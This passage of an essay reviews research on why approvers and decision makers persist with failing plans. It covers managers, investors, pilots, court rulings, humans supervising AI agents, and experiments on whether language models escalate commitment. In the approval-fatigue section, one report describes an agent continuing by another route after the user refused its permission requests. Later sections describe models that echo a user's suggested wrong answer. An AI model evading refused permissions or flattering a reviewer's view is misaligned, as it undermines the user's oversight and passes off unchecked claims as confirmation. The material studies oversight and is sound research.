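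On the other hand, approvers do little of the work, so stopping a project wastes less of their own effort. They may also like the plan less, since a committee that approves twenty projects a year is unlikely to be as fond of any of them as the person who proposed it. This matters because liking a plan may explain much of the responsibility effect. An organisation can also make stopping failing projects part of an approver's job, but it would be odd to ask this of the engineers working on them.

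Approvers could therefore be less likely to notice that a project is failing, but more likely to stop it once they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer has a 90% chance of noticing in time and a 35% chance of then wanting to stop, while an approver has a 40% chance of noticing and an 80% chance of then wanting to stop. Each would stop about 32% of failing projects, but the approver needs better information and the engineer needs somebody else to make the decision.

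### Managers and new products

Companies developing new products must repeatedly decide whether to keep funding them. Schmidt and Calantone's 1998 paper *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* reported that managers who saw identical poor forecasts were more committed to a more innovative product and more likely to continue it. In a 2002 article, the two researchers reported that managers who had started a project were more committed to it, more likely to keep funding it and less likely to think it was failing than managers who had taken one over.

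This supports the case that approvers are exposed, since they also make the first decision. But a manager who starts a product project usually goes on to run it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of approving a project from the effect of running it. The managers also differed on whether the project was failing, which suggests that part of the problem was how they judged the evidence, and that may have nothing to do with who started the project.

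Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, tried to separate these causes. They asked managers to decide whether to launch a product, and later whether to continue with it after bad results. The experiment varied how involved managers were in the first decision, how favourable their first impression was, and how badly the product then did. The researchers also measured what managers believed before and after the bad news, using a model of how a belief about one feature of the market, such as the product's market share, should change:

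new belief = *a* × new information + *b* × old belief about that feature + *c* × old belief about the product as a whole

A sensible manager weights the first two terms by how reliable each source is. The third should have no weight, because liking a product is not evidence about its market share.

Suppose a manager expected a product to win a 20% market share, and two years of sales show 10%. If the sales figures should count three times as much as the forecast, the new estimate is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20, or 12.5%. But if the manager had rated the product 8 out of 10, and each point of enthusiasm adds half a percentage point, the estimate rises to 16.5%. If the product needs 15% to be worth keeping, enthusiasm has changed the decision, and the manager will sincerely report that the numbers support continuing.

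Biyalogorsky and colleagues found that managers could escalate without having been involved in the first decision, mainly because they gave too much weight to their favourable first beliefs when the bad news came. This suggests that approvers are exposed, since they often form their first beliefs by reading a proposal written to persuade them. The finding also gives some support to the view that approvers are less exposed, because one who was lukewarm from the start has less enthusiasm to distort their reading of the figures. The experiment may overstate the effect somewhat, since asking people to state their beliefs before a launch could make them hold those beliefs more firmly.

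Many companies try to limit escalation with a stage-gate process, a series of reviews that a project must pass to get more funding. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied this process at the phone maker Sony Ericsson. Early on, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly show that a business case was wrong. Later they could have done so, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the project and were less inclined to update the case. When somebody did revise a business case downwards, the extra attention this drew from the organisation seemed to make cancellation less likely.

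The last of these findings is the most surprising, because companies hold reviews partly to draw attention to projects in trouble. Perhaps senior people who notice a struggling project want to rescue it, which would fit the preference for action that Feldman and Wong found after bad news. Some rescues may be justified, if senior attention brings better staff or a better plan. Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern in a second company, but two companies are a small sample, and neither chose at random which projects received attention.

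### Investors who can stop after every round

Venture capitalists are close to being pure approvers. They choose a young company and fund it in rounds, while the founders do the work and supply much of the information. Each round is a review point, and an investor who has lost confidence can decline to fund the next one.

In a 2007 article, *Throwing Good Money after Bad?*, Isin Guler found that the more rounds an American venture capital firm had taken part in, the less likely it was to drop an investment, even though the expected returns were falling. Later rounds of venture capital tend to be larger than earlier ones, so the innocent explanation from the eight-step plan, that less remains to be paid, works less well here. The falling returns also count against another innocent explanation, that weak companies drop out early and leave only good ones, since that should have raised expected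 returns.

Guler's interviews pointed to politics inside the firms and relations with outside investors. A partner who has championed a company may not want to tell colleagues that it has failed, and a firm that is raising its next fund may not want to report a loss. As with the director of the records system, these may be good reasons for the partner but poor ones for the people whose money the firm invests.

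The study is good evidence that approvers escalate even with money at stake, expert knowledge and frequent review points, but it does not show that they escalate more than the people they fund. Founders might well have carried on longer if they had controlled the money.

Lenders, like others who approve plans, don't do the work themselves, so the link mentioned earlier between bank manager turnover and written-off loans is weak evidence that changing the approver helps. However, badly run banks may both lose managers and have more loans that clearly need to be written off.

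### Pilots who press on into bad weather

Pilots face a similar choice to people who approve long plans, and their choices have been observed more closely. Some private pilots are allowed to fly only when they can see where they are going. If cloud closes in, they can turn back or land somewhere else, and many of those who don't are killed. This looks like a clear example of people continuing because they have already come so far.

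Some evidence fits that reading. In a 1995 study, David O'Hare and Tracy Smitheram found that pilots were more willing to continue when the choice was described in terms of losses rather than gains. Batt and O'Hare's 2005 report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that pilots were most likely to fly into cloud in the last fifth of the planned distance. Sunk costs or the completion effect could explain this. But forecasts are also older by the end of a flight, so pilots may be meeting weather they did not expect.

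Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare tested the idea more directly in 2002 by putting pilots in a flight simulator and making the weather worsen either early or late in a cross-country flight. Pilots who met the bad weather early flew for longer before diverting than those who met it late, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pilots press on because of the time and effort they have invested. They also gave more optimistic estimates of the conditions. Pilots with more flying experience turned away sooner. The researchers concluded that pilots pressed on at least partly because they misjudged the situation, and that the results did not support growing investment in the flight as the explanation.

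Pilots in a simulator have little reason to reach their destination, since nobody is waiting for them there. The result therefore doesn't rule out sunk costs on real flights. It does show that people can continue into danger because they misread it, even where an observer might easily assume they were unwilling to turn back. An approver reading a monthly report sees less of the situation than a pilot looking through a windscreen, so misreading is probably a larger problem for approvers.

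### Courts and late environmental reviews

A version of the approver argument also appears in American courts. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Opponents often sue, arguing that a study was inadequate, and construction may have started by the time they win.

*Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989) concerned a cargo port that the state of Maine wanted to build on Sears Island. A lower court had refused to halt the project while the case went on, because it saw no irreparable harm. The federal appeals court in Boston told it to reconsider. Judge Stephen Breyer wrote that the harm begins when officials decide without a proper study, because they are then committed and a better study done later is less likely to change the decision. He described the difficulty of stopping a "bureaucratic steam roller"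 and suggested that people have an instinct against tearing down what they have built.

This is almost exactly the worry about de facto irreversible steps, and the agencies in the case were approving somebody else's project. It is weak evidence, though, because it is a judge's view of how officials think. The judge's view has never given opponents an automatic right to stop work. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court held that judges may not presume that a violation of the Act calls for an injunction.

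The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* makes late challenges harder. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had thrown out the federal approval because the environmental study did not adequately cover the drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what a study should cover. It added that courts need not cancel an approval over a flawed study unless there is reason to believe the agency might reject the project after a fuller one.

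If Breyer was right about officials, this last condition makes an approval harder to cancel as the agency becomes more committed, because a committed agency is less likely to reject the project after a second study. The commitment that Breyer treated as part of the harm would then help to protect the decision. The ruling, which dealt with what a study must contain and what should happen if it falls short, did not overturn *Marsh* on whether to halt work in the meantime. A judge can still take the steamroller into account at that stage. The justices also reasoned that repeated litigation delays projects that may be worth building, a concern that counts for less in *Marsh*.

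### What people miss when they oversee AI agents

Someone who asks an AI agent to do a long task does even less of the work than a venture capitalist. The agent drafts a plan, the user approves it, and the agent carries it out. As it works, the agent records its steps and its stated reasons for them in a trace. In principle, the user can read the trace and intervene at any point.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how well this works, each with 12 people. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the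 right answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished work using different kinds of summary. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the steps, correctly judging only 39% of the wrong answers. They did best with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, at 65%, although the tasks differed between the designs. For the third study, the researchers built a new display around that list. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change how often they judged the answer correctly, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

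These studies are too small to give reliable error rates. Still, the last result suggests that a clearer report may not solve the problem, because it can also reassure people who have missed something.

Confidence was an equally poor guide in a larger experiment. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks each with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it or question the agent before handing it over, and the researchers traced how far they got:

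| What happened to the hidden defect | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

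Participants missed or failed to fix 43 of the 71 defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After they saw their first-round results, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, while their average confidence went from 4.17 to 4.09. An approver who asked them how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about the quality of the code. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects they resolved and 5.8 for the others.

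Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents did not. Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but a single later success may be enough to undo that effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 if the agent had done one task correctly in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

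Those tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) instead interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, about how they supervise agents at work. Most of them rarely watched an agent run. When they reviewed the result, they relied on the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it and that a good plan meant good work. This is a sensible way to save time if agents follow their plans. But some of the same developers complained that agents stray and do things nobody asked for, and in those cases the plan describes little more than what the approver wanted.

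The developers also put a good deal of effort into these plans before implementation began. They drafted them with the agent, argued over details and sometimes wrote the hardest piece of code themselves. Approvers like these do some of the work, so if sunk costs affect them at all, they may be more attached to the plan than to the resulting code.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. People who get hundreds of these requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the person granting permission has several roles at once. The user of an agent wants the task finished and is also supposed to stop it if necessary. That weakens one argument in favour of approvers, because a company can appoint a reviewer specifically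 to stop failing projects, but somebody using an agent is trying to get through the day's work.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or hurry more than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear, so even an attentive user might have approved it. The reports leave out sessions that went well, so these figures cannot measure how risky automatic approval is.

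The largest dataset comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), in which Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people as they reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over much the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

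Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers mostly comment on things that need changing. If the agents' code had improved, reviewers would have had less to say and would have approved more of it, even if they read it as carefully as before. The researchers didn't directly measure the code's quality over time, and they concede that the agents may have improved, so their data can't establish whether scrutiny declined.

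*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of a coding agent turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. Perhaps they had stopped examining every step and were saving their attention for moments when something looked wrong. That would be an efficient way to supervise if the important errors were easy to notice.

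One way to reduce fatigue is to have people approve the whole plan once instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the methods already in use and notes that a plan gives the user more information than a bare command does. Approving a long plan also replaces many small decisions with one large decision at the start, which the user then has few natural occasions to revisit.

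People could instead decide in advance which actions to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an automatic reviewer passed on. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

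People who set rules did worst. They let through 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. That rate is high partly because people who had answered "never" were not asked again. For private messages, 17 of the 23 people who were asked said yes. Counting everyone in the group, including two whose rules allowed it automatically, 19 of 35 (54%) let the agent read them, still well above the 35% in the group without rules.

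Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-setting group, so the comparison isn't fully random. Even so, choosing "ask" resembles approving a plan on the understanding that it will be reviewed later. This feels cautious, and it may be, but it decides nothing in advance. Setting a rule might even make people feel that they have already been careful.

### Failing to notice and refusing to stop

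Almost all of these studies of AI agents measure whether people notice a problem. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 39 of the 43 failures happened before the participant had recognised any defect. In the other four, the participant recognised the defect but lacked the skill to repair it, which is different from being reluctant to give up. A reviewer who approves bad code without reading it has not escalated either, because escalation requires the decision-maker to have seen evidence of failure.

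A few observations come closer to a refusal to stop. Several participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues doubted what the agent was doing but let it continue without checking. One saw that the agent was not using the official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Sunk costs may not explain this, since checking takes effort and little depended on the answer.

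Some developers seemed to have no trouble giving up an agent's work. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent halfway through rarely worked, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Another imagined letting agents regenerate a program whenever its requirements changed, and said that developers would have "no attachment" to the code. This is the opposite of doubling-back aversion. The obvious reason is that the developers had mostly given agents small tasks, and little is lost by throwing away ten minutes of a machine's work. They might not so easily give up a plan that has run for three months and that other people have begun to rely on.

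Even a firm decision to stop an agent may not take effect. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

If approvers mainly fail to notice problems, they need clearer evidence, and more time or a tool that points them to the decisions worth checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model monitors for this purpose. If approvers notice problems and still won't stop, better evidence will achieve little. So far, the evidence on AI agents gives good reason to worry that approvers fail to notice problems, but almost no information about their willingness to stop. The evidence from product managers and venture capitalists suggests that both matter, while the simulator study of pilots is a reason not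 to assume unwillingness when a misjudgement would explain the same behaviour.

### An experiment on approvers

No published study seems to test whether sunk costs affect people who approve agents' plans. The closest work tests the agents. Barkett and colleagues put a language model in the position of Staw's students, and *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether search agents become less likely to change strategy after a longer run of dead ends.

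An experiment on approvers could have participants supervise an agent that sorts out a small firm's accounts in ten steps. They would receive a real budget, keep whatever they did not spend, and earn a $5 bonus if the accounts came out right. At a review after the sixth step, everyone would learn that the last four steps cost $2 in total. They would also learn the current chance of success, which would be between 10% and 60%. Under the forward-looking rule, they should continue only if that chance is above 40%.

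Participants would be randomly assigned to pay either $1 or $6 in total for the first six steps, and would learn the price only after the plan had begun. Those who paid $6 would start with $5 more, so both groups would reach the review with the same amount left. Both groups would also have done the same work and have the same work remaining, so the completion effect could not explain a difference between them. If the $6 group continued at lower chances of success than the $1 group, that would be a sunk cost effect.

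To test whether approvers are more exposed, the experimenters would also have to vary participants' roles. Some participants would choose between two plans and approve one. Others would take over a plan that someone else had approved, and a third group would do the first six steps by hand before receiving a standard version of the half-finished accounts. Everyone would rate both plans beforehand to help separate the effect of responsibility from that of preference. Half of each group would get the bad news in plain words and answer a question to check that they understood it, while the other half would have to find it in the agent's trace. The first half's choices would show who is unwilling to stop, and the difference between the halves would show how much people fail to notice.

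Such a study would need far more people than the ones above. If about half of the participants continue, it would need roughly 390 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of past cost. Testing whether the effect is ten points larger among approvers than among people who did the work themselves would require about 3,100 people in total.

A half-hour task also can't reproduce months of public commitment to a plan. A company that runs many agent projects could set up a more realistic test by omitting the cost to date from a random half of its review reports and comparing how many projects its approvers stopped in each group.

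## Whether language models also persist with failing plans

AI agents now draft, carry out and review plans, so their tendency to persist with a failing plan matters as well as the approver's. A system that ignored sunk costs could help an approver who finds it hard to stop. But language models learn from human writing, in which many people defend their bad investments, and the models may have learned to do the same.

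Barkett and colleagues tested for escalation of commitment in 2025 with 6,500 trials of o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. In their first study, the model played the financial executive in Staw's case 500 times in each of the four conditions. After bad results, it gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Staw's students, in contrast, had given more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

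The two conditions differed in more than responsibility. In the prompt (the text given to the model), the responsible executive was told that senior management was watching and that the job depended on sound judgement. The other executive was a new hire, brought in because management was unhappy with the previous leadership. A threat to one's job could be a reason to cut a failing division harder. The gap is also only about half a million dollars. It is statistically clear, but running one model 500 times on nearly the same prompt is more like asking one person 500 times than asking 500 people.

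The division's results affected its funding far more than who had chosen it. A successful division received over $14 million in either case. When the model was responsible for the original choice, its allocations to successful and failing divisions differed by nearly $10 million, compared with about $3 million for responsible participants in the American replication of Staw's experiment.

### Colleagues and personal pressure

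The model behaved very differently when it decided with another copy of itself. In another of the studies, two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division and then decided how to divide the money. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one was the vice-president and the other an assistant, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when they were peers. When the model decided alone as the responsible executive in the first study, it never gave the failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million, so it never escalated, if escalation means giving that division the larger share.

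That would be alarming for anyone who uses several agents to check each other, but at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The reported average share for the consumer division is 46.2% with a superior and 99.2% between peers, identical to the escalation rates. Those two shares would average about 73%, yet the reported overall average is 48.7%. The study also had no trials with good results, so it cannot show whether peers cling to failing divisions in particular or just agree to put most of the money in one place.

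In the last study, the model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while another gained ground. The vice-president had stock options that depended on the declining division, was getting divorced, was paying a child's college tuition and was worried about being fired. On average, the model gave the declining division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

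This prompt changes so many things at once that we can't tell which of them mattered. Barkett and colleagues tested no version without the pressures, so they compared the result with an even split, though nothing in the case makes that the correct answer. The stock options also give the executive a financial interest in the division's future, and acting on that interest is selfish but has nothing to do with sunk costs. The researchers asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs and concerned about reputation, so a model that answers as such a person probably would may just be playing the part. Still, people give agents roles and loyalties in their prompts, and the study suggests that a model which divests sensibly under one description may not do so under another.

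### Whether the models know the experiment

Staw's case is famous, and o4-mini was given it with the original divisions and dates. The model's training data may have included the experiment and its lesson that one should not escalate. If so, its good behaviour on this case is weak evidence that it would behave well on a real project.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate the two using gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The prompts either named the psychological experiment or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook scenario or an invented one with the same structure. In a test of conformity, the model never followed a group's obviously wrong answer when the prompt left the experiment unnamed, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named it and used the textbook task. In every condition of the sunk-cost test,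 mentioning a past investment shifted the share of decisions to continue by less than two percentage points, compared with about 35 points in the human studies Bose used as a benchmark.

So memory of the textbook scenario probably does not explain this result. The questions were easy, though, because they stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective.

A yes-or-no answer to an easy question can also hide a sunk cost effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a decision model called Jev a sunk cost problem from Arkes and Blumer, and Jev chose not to invest in all 2,000 responses. But prior spending still raised the probability that Jev assigned to investing. With the original wording, it rose from 1% to about 6% or 7%, depending on the order of the answers, and with an edited version it rose from zero to about 9%. These increases were too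 small to change Jev's answer, but similar ones could do so in a closer decision.

Larger collections of bias tests are of limited help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes sunk cost items in a family of thirty "judgment" biases and compares each model's answers with and without the feature meant to cause the bias. The average shifts were 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-72B, all older models. Because these figures average over thirty biases, the sunk cost effect alone could be large or absent.

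As a possible remedy, the researchers told the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes. This made their judgement answers 4.4 points less accurate on average. On mental accounting, the tested bias closest to sunk costs, accuracy fell from 33.4% to 16.8%. An approver therefore shouldn't assume that prompting a model to be objective will solve the problem.

### Agents with work behind them

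In a scenario, the model only reads that somebody spent money. An agent halfway through a task can see a record of its own work, which is closer to the position of a person carrying out a long plan. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* tested the effect of such a record. Each agent had to answer a question about a fictional world by searching a small set of documents. Before it began, its history already contained ten searches down a dead end. In control trials, the history had the same shape and length but consisted of irrelevant searches that led in no particular direction. In both cases the agent still had twelve steps available, and the earlier searches did not count against them.

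The dead end made eight of the nine models less likely to try the productive line of search even once. The drop was 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, 15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Apart from Qwen3-Next, the models had always switched after the irrelevant history, so Opus 5 still switched in about 85% of trials after the dead end. But a single productive search counted as a switch, even if the agent had first wasted eight of its twelve steps.

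There are reasons to doubt that this is a sunk cost effect, even though it looks like escalation. In a separate comparison, the prompt described the same work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant, and no model showed a detectable difference. That counts against anything like the responsibility effect, though people respond to other people's sunk costs too. The prompt with the ten dead-end searches also included an instruction to continue from where the agent had left off, so an agent that kept following the dead end may have been following that instruction.

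These are among the newest models in any published test of this kind. The dead-end test did not include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because a safety filter blocked the invented histories. No published experiment seems to cover the leading models at the end of 2026.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the fishing-net game from Holton and colleagues into text and ran each of five models 40 times. The first column of figures shows reluctance to switch, measured as in the original study, where an unbiased player scores zero.

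| Player | Advantage needed to switch | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it almost never switched. It gave up its first choice of animal in only 10 of the 40 runs, and switched only once in each of those. GPT-5 also persisted longer than people did, although the researchers had set it to use minimal reasoning, which may have made it more persistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as persistent as a human player. It may have learned this bias from human text, or it may have trained on the original players' data, which are public. The completion effect could also explain why the models persisted, as it could for people.

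### Repeating failures and giving up too soon

Agents sometimes keep repeating a failed action, and the main experiment by Molinaro and colleagues shows that this need not be a sign of commitment. Players chose which of six potions to brew and then guessed the recipe. A wrong guess left an empty flask, so there was no half-made potion to save, and players could switch potions without penalty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, while getting only 7% of its recipes right. People repeated their choice 54% of the time.

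The potion the model favoured was first on the list in every run. A default to the first option explains this better than attachment to past effort, which would give no reason to prefer that potion. When the researchers changed the potions to acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game, the model's success rate rose to 45%. It still stuck to one goal but tried more ways of reaching it. GPT-5.4, playing through the same website as the human participants, tended to repeat its goals and recipes whether or not they had worked.

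Language models produce text that fits what came before, so a record of the same choice made forty times makes that choice more likely again, whatever each attempt cost. An agent may also repeat an action because it failed to process the error message or found no better option. To separate a sunk cost effect from these causes, an experimenter would have to give agents identical histories of failure and the same remaining budget, but tell some that each attempt had cost $1 and others $100. Neither the search experiment nor the games did this.

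The distinction affects the remedy. A limit on identical retries would stop an agent stuck in a loop, but not one that keeps finding new ways to pursue a hopeless goal.

Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments to imitate people, made the opposite mistake. It abandoned nets that it should have kept filling, and finished about half as many as the human players. GPT-5's excessive persistence lowered its performance by only about 5%. Switching too often therefore did more harm in this game than persisting too long, though Centaur also chose worse alternatives when it switched and often gave invalid answers that the researchers had to discard. An agent that drops a sound plan at every setback is also a real risk, particularly when other people have arranged their work around the plan.

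### Models as reviewers

An approver might use a model only to review a manager's proposals. The remaining study by Barkett and colleagues seems at first to support this. In it, a vice-president who had put money into one division asked o4-mini for advice on investing the next $20 million. When the division had done badly and the vice-president wanted to reinvest in it, the model endorsed the plan in none of 500 trials.

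The model was almost as negative about the alternative, agreeing only 12.6% of the time when the vice-president proposed moving the money out of the failing division. If an approver thinks that a manager is equally likely to propose either plan, and that reinvesting would be the mistake, a "no" from the model raises the chance that the proposed plan is the mistaken one from 50% to just 53%. The prompts about bad results also mentioned that senior management was watching closely, which may have made the model less likely to endorse any plan.

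After good results, the model backed reinvestment in the successful division 5.6% of the time and a move to the other division 85.8% of the time. This is odd, because in the first study it had given most of the money to whichever division was succeeding. Either its answers here depended on something other than results, or somebody mislabelled the conditions. In both cases, the 0% is not good evidence that a model would correct a manager's escalation.

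A manager who is committed to a plan will usually say so when asking for a review, and this can bias the reviewer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* included trials in which the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, mostly because it came across the contrary evidence less often. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no detectable harm. An instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis helped GPT-5.6 Sol but lowered MiniMax M2.5's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though that model opened more of the contrary documents.

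Those questions were about invented people and events, with no money at stake and no plan to abandon. But a manager who writes "I think we should carry on, can you check?" is making much the same request. Some models may repeat the manager's own view, which then reaches the approver apparently confirmed by research.

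## What makes it easier to stop

Older advice on stopping a failing plan concerns people and rules, while using a language model to review the plan is a recent idea. Barry Staw and Jerry Ross drew on the early experiments to recommend that organisations give later decisions to someone new, make failure less dangerous for the manager who admits it, and reward honest reports as well as good results. Other researchers have since studied budgets, targets and anticipated regret. Most of these remedies have some support, but one of the best known did not work when researchers repeated the experiment, and others caused new problems.

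### A new decision maker

If people persist with plans because they chose them, a successor should find it easier to stop. Staw, Barsade and Koput tested this in *Escalation at the credit window* (1997), using nine years of data from 132 California banks. Turnover among senior executives predicted both the money banks set aside for loan losses and the bad loans they wrote off. Loan losses did not predict turnover, which weakens the objection that bad loans drive managers out. A third factor, such as a local recession, could still cause both the turnover and the write-offs.

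New executives may also want to write off loans because losses they declare in their first year count against their predecessor and make later results look better. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (2018), a study of Indian banks, points out that incoming chief executives may change a bank's policies because they know little about the risks it has taken. A cautious newcomer will probably drop some loans that were worth keeping.

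Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the same advice on 123 employees with managerial experience at an engineering firm. Participants imagined that the firm had authorised $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000 of it, but that a competitor now looked likely to win it instead. They could stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the whole $100,000, which meant an average loss of $80,000.

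Half of the participants read that they had authorised the spending themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had. Feedback either praised or criticised the judgement behind the spending. Participants also gave the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the $40,000. With these stakes, the forward-looking rule gives a threshold of 40%.

| Who authorised the spending | Feedback | Continued at a 20% chance | Lowest acceptable chance, average |
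|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Critical | 9 of 29 | 49% |
| Participant | Reassuring | 21 of 31 | 29% |
| Predecessor | Critical | 15 of 30 | 40% |
| Predecessor | Reassuring | 11 of 28 | 41% |

Overall, half of the people who had authorised the spending continued it, compared with 45% of those who took over, so changing the decision maker made little difference. Feedback strongly affected only the people who had authorised the spending. Dunegan and colleagues suggest that firms keep the original decision makers and present disappointing results to them in negative terms.

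The last column is a reason to hesitate. Managers who received criticism wanted a 49% chance, so they would also have refused some gambles worth taking. Successors were about right on average, whatever the feedback. That average is flattering, since individual answers varied widely and it leaves out people who would have continued at any odds. Still, a newcomer's main advantage may be that praise and blame for the first decision don't affect them. (The critical version also described stopping as accepting a loss, which should have encouraged gambling, so the wording doesn't easily explain why this group was the most cautious.)

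Planning to change the approver midway through a project can lead people to understate its costs more at the start. Alexander Brüggen and Joan Luft found this in an experiment with 84 business students, described in the American Accounting Association's *Does changing decision-makers in midstream inhibit initial cost underestimates for capital projects*. In each round, two subordinates proposed projects to a superior, who funded one of them. Subordinates had private information about their costs and could quote a lower figure to win. Halfway through, a superior saw the actual cost and decided whether to continue. Subordinates understated costs by an average of 5.22 experimental dollars when they knew a different superior would make that decision, and by 3.66 when they knew it would be the same one.

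New superiors were more sceptical of underperforming projects, as the usual advice assumes. But this gave subordinates less reason to build a reputation for honest forecasts, because even with one they could be less sure of further funding. The extra 1.56 dollars is about 8% of the 20 dollars that a mid-range project in the experiment would earn.

The prospect of a successor made loan officers' reports more honest at a large multinational bank in Argentina. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied the bank's rule that officers should generally hand over a borrower after three years. The officers managed the lending and also rated each borrower's risk, so a bad rating reflected on their own work. For two years their ratings grew more optimistic and less informative. At the end of the second year, firms with the best rating were as likely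 to default as firms with the second best, after allowing for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, firms with the second-best rating had a default rate 28 percentage points higher than firms with the best.

Officers had good reason to report bad news before they left, because it did two to four times as much damage to their careers if a successor uncovered it than if they reported it themselves. The threat of a handover was enough to improve ratings, since they also improved among officers who ended up keeping their borrowers.

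These results are compatible because different people changed jobs in each study. The Argentine bank replaced the person who reported on the loans, and the successor could expose what that person had hidden. In Brüggen and Luft's experiment, the subordinates stayed but got a new superior. An organisation may therefore get more honest reports by rotating the people who report on a plan than by rotating those who approve it, though neither study compared the two.

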